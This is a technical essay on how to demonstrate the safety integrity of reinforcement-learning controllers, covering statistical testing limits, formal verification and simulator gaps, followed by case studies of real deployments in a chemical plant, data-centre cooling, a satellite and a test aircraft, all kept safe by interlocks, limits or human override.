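These are the shortest possible tests because they assume no failures. If one failure occurs, the required total rises from 3/λ to about 4.7/λ. A controller that is only slightly better than the limit will probably not pass. One that fails at half the permitted rate has a 22% chance of completing the test without a failure, and a controller needs a failure rate nearly 30 times lower than the limit to have a 90% chance.

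### What the arithmetic assumes

Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who wants to use an operating system at SIL 3 and has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours. That is more than three times the number in the table, but they conclude that "plugging in the numbers" like this generally doesn't work. The formula applies only when the software's response depends solely on its present input, the chance of failure stays constant, future inputs have the same distribution as past ones, and somebody notices every failure.

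A policy with frozen weights and no memory meets the condition about its response better than most software does. But whether the arm hurts someone depends on a sequence of actions. For software that builds up a history, Ladkin and Littlewood treat everything between two resets as a single input. By the same reasoning, a whole mission of thousands of steps from a fresh start would count as one trial.

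Even a small difference between past and future inputs can violate the condition about future inputs. In some critical software, a particular combination of inputs switches on a maintenance mode in which the software stops doing its normal job. If that combination never occurred in the old logs but sometimes occurs at the new site, the software will fail there, even though the inputs are otherwise identical. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software didn't depend on GPS, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

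It is hard to notice every failure of a controller when another system can override it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a monitor that can override a vehicle's planned movement. If the monitor brakes and there is no accident, that doesn't show whether braking was necessary. Analysts have to work out what would have happened without the braking, usually in a simulation. The same applies to a policy tested behind a safety filter, because the filter hides the policy's mistakes.

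Salako and Muhammad also find that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from logs that record failures without their type, even when they try to use the logs cautiously. For example, a monitor can fail by braking for no reason or by missing a pedestrian, and the consequences are very different. Salako and Muhammad add that successive decisions are often linked, so treating them as independent trials is at best an approximation. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) addresses this with a model in which the chance of failure can change after a failure.

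According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly at SIL 4, while acknowledging that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. Ladkin and Littlewood object to the standard's reliance on development methods for software. They argue that software inherits a reliability target from its safety function, so demonstrating that it meets the target should be routine, but they know of very few cases where anyone has done so. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in all of them.

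### Ways to shorten the test

Two papers from 1993 set out the classic case against relying on tests. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider an aircraft system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must not exceed 10⁻⁹. At that limit, its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would take 114 years on average, and they doubt that anyone could afford more than about ten copies.

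SIL 2 is a much easier target, and many simulated copies can run at once. Ten thousand simulated arms running at normal speed would accumulate 3 million hours in 12.5 days. At ten decisions a second, that is 108 billion steps, the same number as in 216 training runs from Tomilin and colleagues' benchmark. Computing power is therefore not the main obstacle at this level.

Butler and Finelli also considered accelerated testing. If a system receives one input a month and testers can check an input in a tenth of a second, testing to the aircraft target takes only 16 days. But a flight controller handles at least ten inputs a second, and nobody can reduce that number. They add that checking whether an answer is correct often takes longer than computing it. This is less of a problem in a simulator that runs faster than real time and detects collisions automatically, though it can detect only the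 kinds of harm its developers included.

The other 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asks how much prior evidence can help. If an observer starts with no opinion about a system and sees it run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it will survive another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is only an even chance of another 1,000. An observer who concludes from such a test that the system will probably last a million hours must essentially have believed it beforehand. A good record with earlier products doesn't justify that belief. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, the same reasoning gives only an 11 in 12 chance that it will succeed again.

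Later researchers developed conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only a partial statement of prior belief. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes the principle: consider every complete set of beliefs that fits the statement, and report the result from the least favourable one. Suppose an assessor believes with probability p that the controller has no dangerous fault at all. In the least favourable case, a faulty controller fails at a rate just above λ. After T hours without failure, the assessor's confidence that the rate is no higher than λ is

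p / (p + (1 − p) e^(−λT))

With p at 50%, reaching 95% confidence in a rate of 10⁻⁶ still takes 2.9 million hours of testing. With p at 90%, it takes about 750,000 hours, or 85 years. Strong prior evidence cuts the test time by about three-quarters, but the assessor has to justify the 90%.

For conventional software, the development process can provide some of that justification. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) suggests strict development to SIL 3 of IEC 61508 as one possible source. This argument is hard to apply to a learned policy, because nobody specified and reviewed its behaviour in the way the standard requires.

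Learned systems also tend to fail occasionally during testing, whereas published versions of the method had assumed no failures, which suits a nuclear protection system. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) therefore extended the method to autonomous vehicles. Salako and Muhammad describe another option, staged deployment, in which safe operation at a small scale supports a cautious prediction about the next stage. This limits exposure while evidence accumulates, but the system must still complete the required operating hours.

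### A robot arm that received SIL 2

Researchers have very rarely tried to assign a SIL to a learned robot controller. Abbas, Mehak and colleagues (2024) tried in *Safety-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Cobots*, with help from a functional safety expert at Pilz, an industrial automation company. They trained two policies in simulation to pick up a cube with a UR5 robot arm. The ordinary policy's reward depended on the distance to the cube and on gripping it. The safety-trained policy's reward also included penalties for collisions, excessive joint speed, and collisions at more than 250 mm/s, a limit taken from ISO 10218. The penalty for breaking that limit was 0.5, a tenth of the reward for gripping the cube.

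They then ran both policies on a real arm without further training. Each policy had 20 tests with only a cube on the table, and a similar number with a bar in the way. (The published rates for the bar correspond to 19 tests.)

| Result on the real arm | Ordinary policy, no bar | Safety-trained policy, no bar | Ordinary policy, bar | Safety-trained policy, bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful grasps | 3 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
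| Successful grasps without a violation | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Collisions per test | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Collisions with the bar per test | | | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Speed violations per test | 0.20 | 1.05 | 0.26 | 2.05 |

Without the bar, safety training raised the success rate from 15% to 25%, but collisions rose from 4 to 8 and speed violations from 4 to 21. With the bar, the safety-trained policy collided less often but broke the speed limit about eight times as often. The abstract reports a 2.5% improvement in success without violations on the real arm, which amounts to one additional grasp.

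To determine the SIL, Abbas and colleagues divided the number of steps by the number of collisions and speed violations to get the mean time to failure, and used its inverse as the probability of failure on demand. On the real arm, the ordinary policy averaged 440 steps between violations and the safety-trained one 742, which gives probabilities of 0.0023 and 0.0013. In simulation, the safety-trained policy did slightly worse than the ordinary one, with 550 steps against 594. All four probabilities lie between 0.001 and 0.01, so both policies received SIL 2.

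The real-arm figures are hard to reconcile with the violation counts. The safety-trained policy had more than twice as many violations, so it would have needed to run for four or five times as many steps to go longer between them. The paper doesn't report the number of steps. Its formula for the probability also contains the term 1 − MTTF, which would make the result negative, although the published values are simple inverses of the MTTF.

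The larger problem is that the calculation counts failures per step rather than per demand. A demand is an occasion when the safety function has to act, such as a person coming within reach. Most steps contain no demand. If one step in 100 did, 742 steps would include about seven demands, and one failure in seven is too many even for SIL 1. Counting steps also makes a faster control loop look safer. If the same arm made the same movements but received ten times as many commands per second, its calculated probability of failure would drop to a tenth and it would appear to meet SIL 3.

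The violation rate also needs converting from steps to hours. At ten steps a second, one violation every 742 steps is one every 74 seconds, so the arm would average about 49 violations an hour. That is nearly 50 million times the SIL 2 limit for continuous operation.

A SIL limits dangerous failures, and Abbas and colleagues describe the failures they recorded as non-hazardous. If none of the recorded violations was dangerous, dividing by their number doesn't measure the quantity that the SIL limits. If some were dangerous, Abbas and colleagues would have to identify them and count only those.

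Even a correctly measured rate for the policy would leave out the hardware and the development process, which a SIL also covers. The policy also doesn't perform a distinct safety function, since "pick up the cube without hitting anything" is the arm's ordinary task with a restriction. The study is useful as an early test of whether a penalty based on a safety standard carries over to a real robot, though the penalty for the speed limit did not.

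### Proofs about neural networks

Tests cover only the inputs that somebody tries. A neural network verifier instead attempts to prove that every input in a given range produces an acceptable output. For the arm, engineers might want to prove that the policy never commands a speed above 250 mm/s when the measured distance to a person is below two metres, whatever the joint angles.

Verifiers commonly carry ranges of values through the network to bound its output. Take a tiny network whose output is max(0, x) + max(0, −x), where x lies between −1 and 1. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so adding the ranges gives a maximum of 2, although the true maximum is 1. The verifier can improve the estimate by splitting the range of x at zero, a method called branch and bound. In each half, one of the terms is zero, so the maximum comes out as 1. In the worst case, the number of pieces doubles with every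 neuron the verifier has to split, so large networks can take far too long to verify.

The annual competition for these tools gives a good idea of what researchers consider feasible. It grew from eight teams in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, to eleven in 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the latest set of problems, which includes these:

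| Network | Parameters | Inputs | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simplified quadrotor | 275 | 6 | The controller keeps the quadrotor stable within a region |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | The certificate is valid |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | The turn advice satisfies ten properties |
| Aircraft taxiing from camera images | 203,000 | 4 | The output stays close to that of a simpler model |
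| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | Small changes to chosen pixels don't change the classification |

The property checked for the largest network is the weakest. Showing that a classifier still recognises a picture after slight changes to some pixels is little evidence that it would recognise one taken in fog. The properties closest to functional safety are those checked for networks with a handful of inputs. Such networks can still be useful. The collision-avoidance networks have only 300 neurons each, and proofs that once took anywhere from seconds to days now have a time limit of under two minutes in the competition.

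Most of these proofs concern a single decision, whereas the requirements on a controller usually concern whole missions. The quadrotor problem covers a whole flight by using a function similar to a control barrier function. If the tool proves that the function decreases at every step throughout a region, stability follows for the whole flight. However, the quadrotor in the proof is a small neural network trained to imitate the real dynamics, so the result holds only for that network. The taxiing problem has a similar limitation, because a second network generates the camera images from four numbers and the proof covers only images that this network can generate.

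The verifiers can also make mistakes. Many assume exact arithmetic, while a controller computes with rounded numbers, and for inputs very close to a limit the answer can depend on the software that runs the network. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and gives 10 for a right one, and one of its problem sets includes hard-to-find violations to expose unsound tools. Developers wrote the 2026 runner-up in two months, mostly with an AI coding system. A developer who uses a verifier's proof in a safety case also has to justify trusting the verifier. Salako and Muhammad note that ISO 26262 requires such confidence in software tools.

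Within its limits, a proof is stronger than any test result because it rules out a failure instead of bounding its rate. Its main limitation, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, is that it applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings. If the distance sensor misses the person, the arm may move at full speed without contradicting the theorem.

### Models of the whole mission

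Probabilistic model checking, which Imrie and colleagues used on their delivery vehicle, covers whole missions, but only in a simplified model. The model needs a probability for each transition, and the important ones are the hardest to estimate. If a dangerous transition never occurs in 5,000 trials, the obvious estimate is zero, and the model checker will report no risk from it. But at 95% confidence, the true probability could be as high as 0.06%. On a mission with 100 opportunities for that transition, the risk could be almost 6%. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* therefore uses conservative Bayesian inference for catastrophic failures, since operators will usually have only failure-free data about them.

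A simplified model may also leave out the behaviour that causes an accident. Littlewood and Strigini make this criticism of models that engineers derive from a design, because these models assume that the program moves between its parts as the designer planned. A learned policy has no such plan, so analysts have to choose which states to group together, and the policy may act differently in two situations that look alike in the model.

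### Searching for failures

Search-based testing uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next ones, to find failures faster than random testing. *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* (Zolfagharian, 2024) describes STARLA, which does this with a genetic algorithm. STARLA scores recorded episodes by their reward, by how uncertain the agent was about its actions, and by a separate model's prediction of how likely they are to fail. It then joins the beginning of one promising episode to the end of another at a point where the agent treats the two situations as equivalent. It also makes small changes to some states, such as a slightly different speed. Finally, it runs the most promising results to see which ones actually fail.

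Zolfagharian tested STARLA on two standard toy problems. In Cart-Pole, where a cart balances a pole, it found an average of 2,367 failing episodes, against 1,789 for random testing with the same budget. In Mountain Car, the averages were 466 and 390. These agents failed often even under random testing, in about a third of the Cart-Pole episodes and 13% of the Mountain Car episodes. The search would have far fewer failures to learn from if the controller were close to meeting a SIL.

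*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) argues that searches guided by low reward don't work well on well-trained agents, whose rewards are nearly always high. Its method, PRT, instead concentrates on the parts of a task that people would expect to be difficult. *FairTest* (2026) reports that this halves the effort of finding a failure compared with random testing.

Finding failures doesn't measure how often they occur. STARLA selects unusual episodes, so its 2,367 failures can't be converted into a rate per hour, and a search that finds no failures may have missed them. As with rare-event sampling, testers can calculate a rate only if they know how often each case occurs in practice. The failures can still help with repairing the controller. Zolfagharian derived rules from them, one of which describes a cart close to the right-hand edge with the pole leaning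 strongly to the right, but says in the thesis that such rules aren't enough to judge the risk of deployment.

### Errors in the simulator

A simulator can greatly underestimate how often a controller breaks a speed limit, as Abbas and colleagues found. In simulation without the bar, both policies averaged 0.018 speed violations per test. On the real arm, the ordinary policy averaged 11 times as many and the safety-trained policy 58 times as many. The comparison is imperfect because the simulated figures include tests of earlier versions of the policies during training. Abbas and colleagues suspect that the simulator's physics engine caused the discrepancy, particularly the way it calculates contact.

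Developers also could not correct the simulated results by multiplying them all by one factor, such as 11, because the ratio of violations on the real arm to violations in simulation differed between the two policies. The ratio was larger for the policy trained to respect the simulated limit.

Rare events are an even bigger problem. Suppose that reflective packaging blinds the distance sensor once in 100,000 hours and the arm then hits someone, but the simulator contains no reflective packaging. The policy could complete 3 million simulated hours without a failure even though its real failure rate was ten times the SIL 2 limit. Developers can compare the simulator with a real arm in everyday situations, but confirming that the simulator reproduces events this rare takes the kind of long real-world test they were trying to avoid.

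### New conditions and new weights

A test result applies to the conditions of the test. In an example from Salako and Muhammad, the evidence comes from one "operational slice": city driving by day on dry roads, at a junction with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 m/s, with version 5.2 of the software. Suppose the arm has 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour on a dry floor and 10⁻⁵ on a wet one. At a site where the floor is wet 1% of the time, its overall rate is about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, well within SIL 2. At a site where the floor is wet half the time, the same controller's rate is about 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is too high for SIL 2.

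An engineer can ask about wet floors in advance, but learned systems also pose the problem that nobody can say exactly which conditions their training covered. The National Academies explain that coverage is hard even to define for camera images, because every image is far from every other in raw pixels. Existing methods also have difficulty recognising when a new input falls outside the conditions covered in training. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) therefore calls for maintaining the safety argument after deployment, using indicators that warn when one of its claims may no longer hold.

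If the warning comes, developers will probably want to retrain the policy, which gives them a new program. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about ordinary bug fixes. A fix can introduce a new fault that is worse than the original, with no limit on how much worse, and the only way they saw to regain confidence was to run the system for a long time again. The effects of retraining are harder to contain than those of a bug fix because retraining can change every weight in the network. Teaching the arm to slow down on wet floors might alter how it moves on dry ones.

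*DreamTest* (2026) found that failures recorded during training don't always recur in the finished agent, so testers have to rerun each case on that agent before counting it as a failure.

Engineers already have procedures for such changes. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls for updating, reviewing and reissuing the assurance case after every design change. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) proposes labelling each piece of evidence with the versions it depends on, so that software can flag evidence that has become doubtful. After retraining, such a system would flag every test and proof that involved the policy. Developers can repeat the simulations and proofs automatically, but they can't quickly replace evidence from years of real operation.

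Frequent updates can therefore keep a fleet from reaching its target. A thousand robots that each work 500 hours a month accumulate 3 million hours in six months, enough for a SIL 2 claim if nothing goes wrong. If the developers retrain the policy every month, each version gets only 500,000 hours, which supports a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁶ and thus SIL 1. Salako and Muhammad cite methods for carrying some confidence from one version to the next, but these require evidence that the change was an improvement. A separate safety filter avoids most of this problem, unless the new policy puts the filter in situations that its tests didn't cover.

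## Where reinforcement learning controls real equipment, and what keeps it safe there

Reinforcement learning runs part of a chemical plant in Japan. It has also controlled cooling in large buildings, turned a small satellite and flown a modified fighter aircraft. In each case, safety depended on an interlock, a fixed limit, a conventional controller or a person, and the developers do not claim a safety integrity level (SIL) for the learned part in their accounts. Organisations hold back from wider use partly for technical reasons and partly because the savings can be modest and a failure expensive.

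### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, in Yokkaichi, Japan. Conventional automation could not control one of the distillation columns there. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators had to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. A policy that ENEOS developed with Yokogawa, an automation company, now controls both valves.

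The policy learned in a simulator that engineers built from plant data. For six months, operators then reviewed its proposed settings and typed in the ones they accepted. It took direct control on 17 January 2022 and ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or a batch outside specification. Yokogawa (2023) announced its formal adoption after almost a year of testing, with steam use 40% lower than under manual control. By 2026 the technology had been in routine use for more than four years. (Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage.)

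Rule-based limits restrict what the policy can do, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks remain active. Operators can also switch the policy off and return to conventional control. An ENEOS manager told Yokogawa's user conference that the AI model "was never the only safety barrier". In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the first 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of.

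The four-year trial is long for this field, at about 35,000 hours. Even with no dangerous failures, this record would show with 95% confidence only that the dangerous failure rate is below about 9 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, nearly nine times the upper limit for SIL 1. More than one policy may also have run during those hours. Yokogawa announced that the same model stayed in use after changes to the plant during a maintenance shutdown, but later reported that a new version took over after a shutdown in April 2022. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns. These uncertainties matter little to ENEOS because it relies on the interlocks for protection and uses the policy only to save steam.

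### Cooling data centres and large buildings

In 2016, Google began using software that recommended cooling settings to its data-centre operators, and it later let the software apply the settings directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how the system works. Every five minutes, neural networks predict how much energy different combinations of settings would use. The system picks the combination with the lowest predicted use among those that satisfy its safety constraints. Energy efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30% better nine months later.

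Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms for Google's data centre AI. The AI discards actions it has low confidence in, and the data centre's local control system checks each instruction against its own constraints before carrying it out. If the AI violates a constraint, the system automatically switches to a neutral state, with conventional rules as a backup. Operators can take over at any time. Google also restricted the AI to a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some savings for reliability. The account dates from 2018, when the AI had been in direct control for only months, so Google's current mechanisms may differ.

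*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) counts this as reinforcement learning, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not, because the public sources don't rule out ordinary predictive control. The survey does count a later trial in two commercial buildings, which is described in much more detail.

In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) adapted Google's algorithm for a university and for a complex with shops, apartments and a clinic. Their controller chose settings such as water temperatures and pump flow every five minutes. For three months at each site, it alternated daily with a rule-based controller from Trane, a maker of building management systems. It used 9% less energy than Trane's controller at one site and 13% less at the other, and kept sensor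 readings within the constraints about as often.

The trial shows what happens when people have to write constraints for an actual building. There were 59 constraints on actions and 24 on sensor readings. The software could guarantee the first kind by discarding any action that broke one. A sensor reading also depends on the weather and on how many people are in the building, so the controller had to predict it. Ten neural networks each made a prediction, and the controller allowed an action only if

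μ + σ ≤ u

where μ is the average prediction, σ is the spread between the networks and u is the limit. (For a minimum, the margin goes the other way.) The more the networks disagreed, the further the controller stayed from the limit. Luo and colleagues had considered penalties instead, but found it very hard to get anyone to say how large each penalty should be.

Facility managers could easily tell whether a given situation was acceptable, but had never had to write every constraint as an exact formula. Some of their constraints conflicted, leaving no permitted action. When this happened, or the learned controller exceeded a constraint by more than a tolerable amount, control returned to Trane's rules until someone at Trane switched it back. Other constraints were so tight that Trane's own controller violated them, so the team relaxed these. Relaxing a comfort limit is ordinary tuning, but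 engineers would have to revisit the hazard analysis before relaxing a safety limit.

### A satellite and a fighter aircraft

On 30 October 2025, a learned policy turned InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite, to a commanded orientation. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) calls this the first successful test of an AI-based attitude controller in orbit. The team had trained the policy entirely in simulation. Once a second, it set the torque on three reaction wheels, which turn the satellite one way by spinning the other way. The pointing error fell below 1° on every axis after 114 seconds and stayed there for the remaining 276 seconds of recorded data. The real wheels sometimes took up to 20 seconds to start, a delay the simulator did not include, but this caused no critical problems in the tests.

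A failure analysis had found that fast rotation could strain the satellite's flexible antennas and interfere with communication and solar power. The satellite's protection, called the Safety Cage, therefore limits the speed and torque of the wheels. A separate monitoring module switches the policy off if the satellite rotates faster than 20° per second about any axis. The satellite then drifts with its actuators idle, which is safe because its solar panels collect more energy than it uses even while it tumbles. Each experiment could last at most 15 minutes.

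The limits became stricter after launch, when the original policy was already complete. That policy had been trained without a rotation limit, but the Cage could enforce one immediately. Djebko and colleagues later retrained the policy with a penalty for rotating faster than 10° per second, to keep it well away from the shutdown threshold. One weakness for functional safety is that the Cage is part of the satellite's existing attitude-control software. An assessor would want to know whether a fault in that software could disable both the policy and its monitor.

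A mistake matters more in the X-62A because this modified F-16 carries people. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that machine-learning agents flew it in mock dogfights against crewed F-16s in 2023, during a programme of 21 test flights. Machine learning had been prohibited in such systems because of the high risk and the lack of independent control. Safety pilots on the X-62A could disengage the AI independently, but never had to during the dogfights. DARPA, the US defence research agency behind the programme, continued the demonstrations in 2024.

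Stickney's *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests* describes a campaign from early 2026 in which an agent trained by reinforcement learning evaded simulated missiles. The agent flew more than 100 test points, again with safety pilots ready to intervene. Engineers sometimes revised the software within hours of a flight, so the earlier flights were weaker evidence about the current version.

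A pilot is a less dependable safeguard than an interlock at high speed. In the 2023 dogfights, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart, and the safety pilots would have had to recognise a dangerous manoeuvre well before that point. But the test team built up to these encounters gradually, starting with defensive manoeuvres.

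### What the cases have in common

In all five cases, people could remove the learned controller and either run the equipment another way or leave it alone. The column and the chillers went back to conventional control, the satellite could drift, and a pilot could fly the aircraft.

The learned part's failures were also mostly tolerable. A poor decision at the cooling plants would usually waste energy, and one in Yokkaichi would waste steam or product as long as the interlocks worked. The aircraft was the only case where the policy's next few commands could put people in immediate danger, and it flew under test conditions rather than in routine service.

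Power grids, by contrast, have no comparable safe state, because shutting one down causes a blackout. Manczak, Viebahn and van Hoof tested the controllers in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) only in simulation, although Viebahn works for TenneT, a grid operator. They noted that even the best agents in a series of simulated competitions failed more than 30% of the test scenarios. Malik's 2026 grid controller has also run only in simulation.

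The five cases show how organisations have made deployment acceptable so far, and none of them did it by showing that the policy itself met a SIL. But five cases can't establish that a fallback is necessary for adoption. Their developers also chose what to publish, and companies have little reason to announce a failed trial.

### Technical obstacles

In 2019 Gabriel Dulac-Arnold, Daniel Mankowitz and Todd Hester published a list of challenges for reinforcement learning in real systems. Manczak and colleagues cite a 2021 version to support their point that much of the research relies on assumptions that rarely hold in practice. Mankowitz also worked on the commercial cooling trial, where several of the listed problems arose.

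The worst problem was probably a shortage of useful data. Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator, and a controller that acts every five minutes produces only about 300 examples a day. The facility managers expected the learned controller to match the existing one within a few weeks. Trane's controller had produced about ten times as much data, but it followed fixed rules and rarely varied its actions. Networks trained on these records learned to predict energy use from the conditions alone, so they predicted well but were useless for choosing an action. The team fixed this partly by training only on data that the learned controller had generated.

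The equipment also changed during the trial. Temperature sensors drifted, and their readings jumped when someone recalibrated them. Dirt gradually reduces a chiller's efficiency, and cleaning restores it at once. A policy trained on last month's data may therefore be wrong this month, even if the building and its use have not changed.

Some actions affected the system for much longer than others. A new water flow setting takes effect within about five minutes, but a chiller should not switch on and off more than once every two hours. Luo and colleagues used hand-written rules to set the number of chillers and let the policy control the faster settings. *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* instead trains separate agents for the different time scales, but only in simulation.

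The controller also needed to choose among as many as 100,000 candidate actions within a minute, under rules that changed with the weather. The trial was too short to measure how much each of the team's solutions helped. It is good evidence of the problems the engineers encountered, but not of which ones would stop a typical project.

Learning on expensive equipment is harder to justify. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, says that comparing new control strategies on a live supercomputer is infeasible and too costly. It recommends starting in simulation, then testing with real hardware, then running the policy in "shadow mode", where it receives live data but its decisions are only logged, and then letting it control a non-critical part of the plant. Shadow mode adds no risk, but it can't show how the plant would have responded to the policy's decisions. ENEOS operators got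 that information by entering the settings by hand for six months.

*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that algorithms for learned cooling control have advanced faster than the evidence from deploying them. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes the use of deep reinforcement learning in production-scale data centres as still in its early stages.

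### Modest savings and expensive outages

The reported savings are smaller where the comparison is stricter. ENEOS saved 40% of its steam compared with manual control, and Google improved by about 30% on its own past performance. The savings were 9% and 13% against Trane's controller, which engineers had tuned before the trial. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* cites a tropical data centre that saved 5.5% at part load and 3% at full load. These are different plants, so the baseline may not explain the whole difference.

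Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that the savings vendors and operators report are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site would save. Luo and colleagues found that savings varied widely even within one building. Their controller saved less in hot weather and under heavy load, probably because equipment running close to its maximum leaves the controller few choices. A buyer in a hot climate can therefore expect below-average savings.

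These systems take a lot of engineering, which modest savings have to justify. ENEOS and Yokogawa started work in August 2020 on a project subsidised by the Japanese government, and handed control of two valves to the system 17 months later. The paper on the two commercial buildings has 36 authors from three companies. Luo and colleagues say that wide use will require less engineering at each new site. A detailed physical model could supply training data, but they consider the effort hard to justify for an older building unless it is already due for a major equipment upgrade.

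The possible loss is also large compared with the saving. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) asked operators who had suffered a significant outage what the most damaging one had cost. Of the 77 who answered, 52% said between $100,000 and $1 million, and 19% said more than $1 million. If a data centre spends $1 million a year on electricity for cooling and a learned controller saves 10% of it, one additional outage costing $1 million would cancel ten years of savings, before counting the price of the controller.

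The same survey asked which decisions operators would leave to an AI system that had been adequately trained on historical data.

| Decision | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% |
| Predictive maintenance | 70% | 65% |
| Writing operating procedures | 55% | 55% |
| Controlling equipment, such as cooling set points | 35% | 31% |
| Staffing and shifts | 21% | 24% |
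| Changing the configuration of equipment | 14% | 16% |
| None of these | 6% | 9% |

Operators were more than twice as willing to let AI interpret a sensor as to let it act on equipment. The fall from 35% to 31% could easily be sampling error, since each figure comes from a little over 600 people. The question didn't specify the type of AI, and Donnellan and colleagues suspect that opinions reflect reports about consumer chatbots, so the results are weak evidence about reinforcement learning.

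The question also covered only what operators would allow, not their reasons for allowing or refusing it. Liability is a plausible obstacle, but the answers don't show whether the operators who refused were worried about it, about performance or about their jobs.

Vendors gave more direct commercial reasons. In Uptime Institute's *The Vendor Perspective* (2026), 38% of suppliers of data-centre equipment and services neither offered AI features nor planned to. Their top reasons were that AI didn't fit their current strategy and customers showed little demand. Demand may stay low partly because successful users don't publicise their results. Donnellan and colleagues report that few organisations have experience with AI designed for data centres, and that those with experience are reluctant to share results for fear of losing a competitive advantage. They conclude that this lack of public case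 studies is slowing adoption.

### Two professions that seldom meet

In their 2025 report, the National Academies present the divide between machine learning and safety engineering as their most important finding. The two communities differ in methods, standards and culture, and have very little contact. Machine learning researchers appear ready to enter safety-critical fields without carefully examining all the risks, while safety engineers are sceptical of AI models. These findings concern machine learning in general, so they may not apply equally to every use of reinforcement learning.

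The report contrasts a 5% error rate on a well-known image recognition test, which machine learning researchers consider excellent, with failure rates below 10⁻⁹ for critical subsystems. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because an error on one picture is not the same as the failure of a subsystem, but they show how differently the two professions use the word "reliable".

The cooling trial shows why projects need both kinds of knowledge. Luo and colleagues say they found their solutions only because they spent considerable time learning about cooling from experts and from running the system. For example, they tested whether their networks had learned that running too many chillers at low load wastes energy. Designing that test required knowledge of both chillers and neural networks.

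It is harder to say how scarce people who understand both policy training and hazard analysis are. More than half of the respondents in Donnellan and colleagues' survey had difficulty finding qualified candidates for open jobs, but the question covered data-centre jobs in general. A company that struggles to hire electricians may well struggle to hire someone with both skills, though the survey doesn't test this.

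### The case that adoption is faster than critics say

Published research probably undercounts deployments, because a company can buy a working controller without writing a paper about it. Uptime Institute's vendor survey found that 37% of suppliers already offer AI features and another 25% are developing them. Cooling and energy management are the leading uses. Uptime Institute (2025) names three software products that set equipment parameters automatically, from Vigilent, Phaidra and Etalytics. Yokogawa has sold its reinforcement learning controller as a commercial service since February 2023.

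Reinforcement learning has also been deployed outside the five cases. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* describes a cooling system that the telecommunications company TELUS launched with Canada's Vector Institute for its network sites. The system's agents trained in a building model calibrated against actual energy data. Djebko and colleagues point to notable progress with machine learning in four-legged and humanoid robots, which would not appear in a count of industrial plants.

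Organisations can progress quickly once they decide to try machine learning. The X-62A team went from installing its first AI agents to flying mock dogfights in less than a year, in a field where machine learning had previously been prohibited. Donnellan and colleagues expect data-centre operators' opinions to change considerably as they gain experience with specialised tools.

The main weakness in this argument is that "AI feature" is a broad term. It includes programs that predict when a pump will need maintenance and chatbots that draft operating procedures. The vendor survey therefore can't show how many products use reinforcement learning, or how many of those send commands to equipment without an operator's approval.

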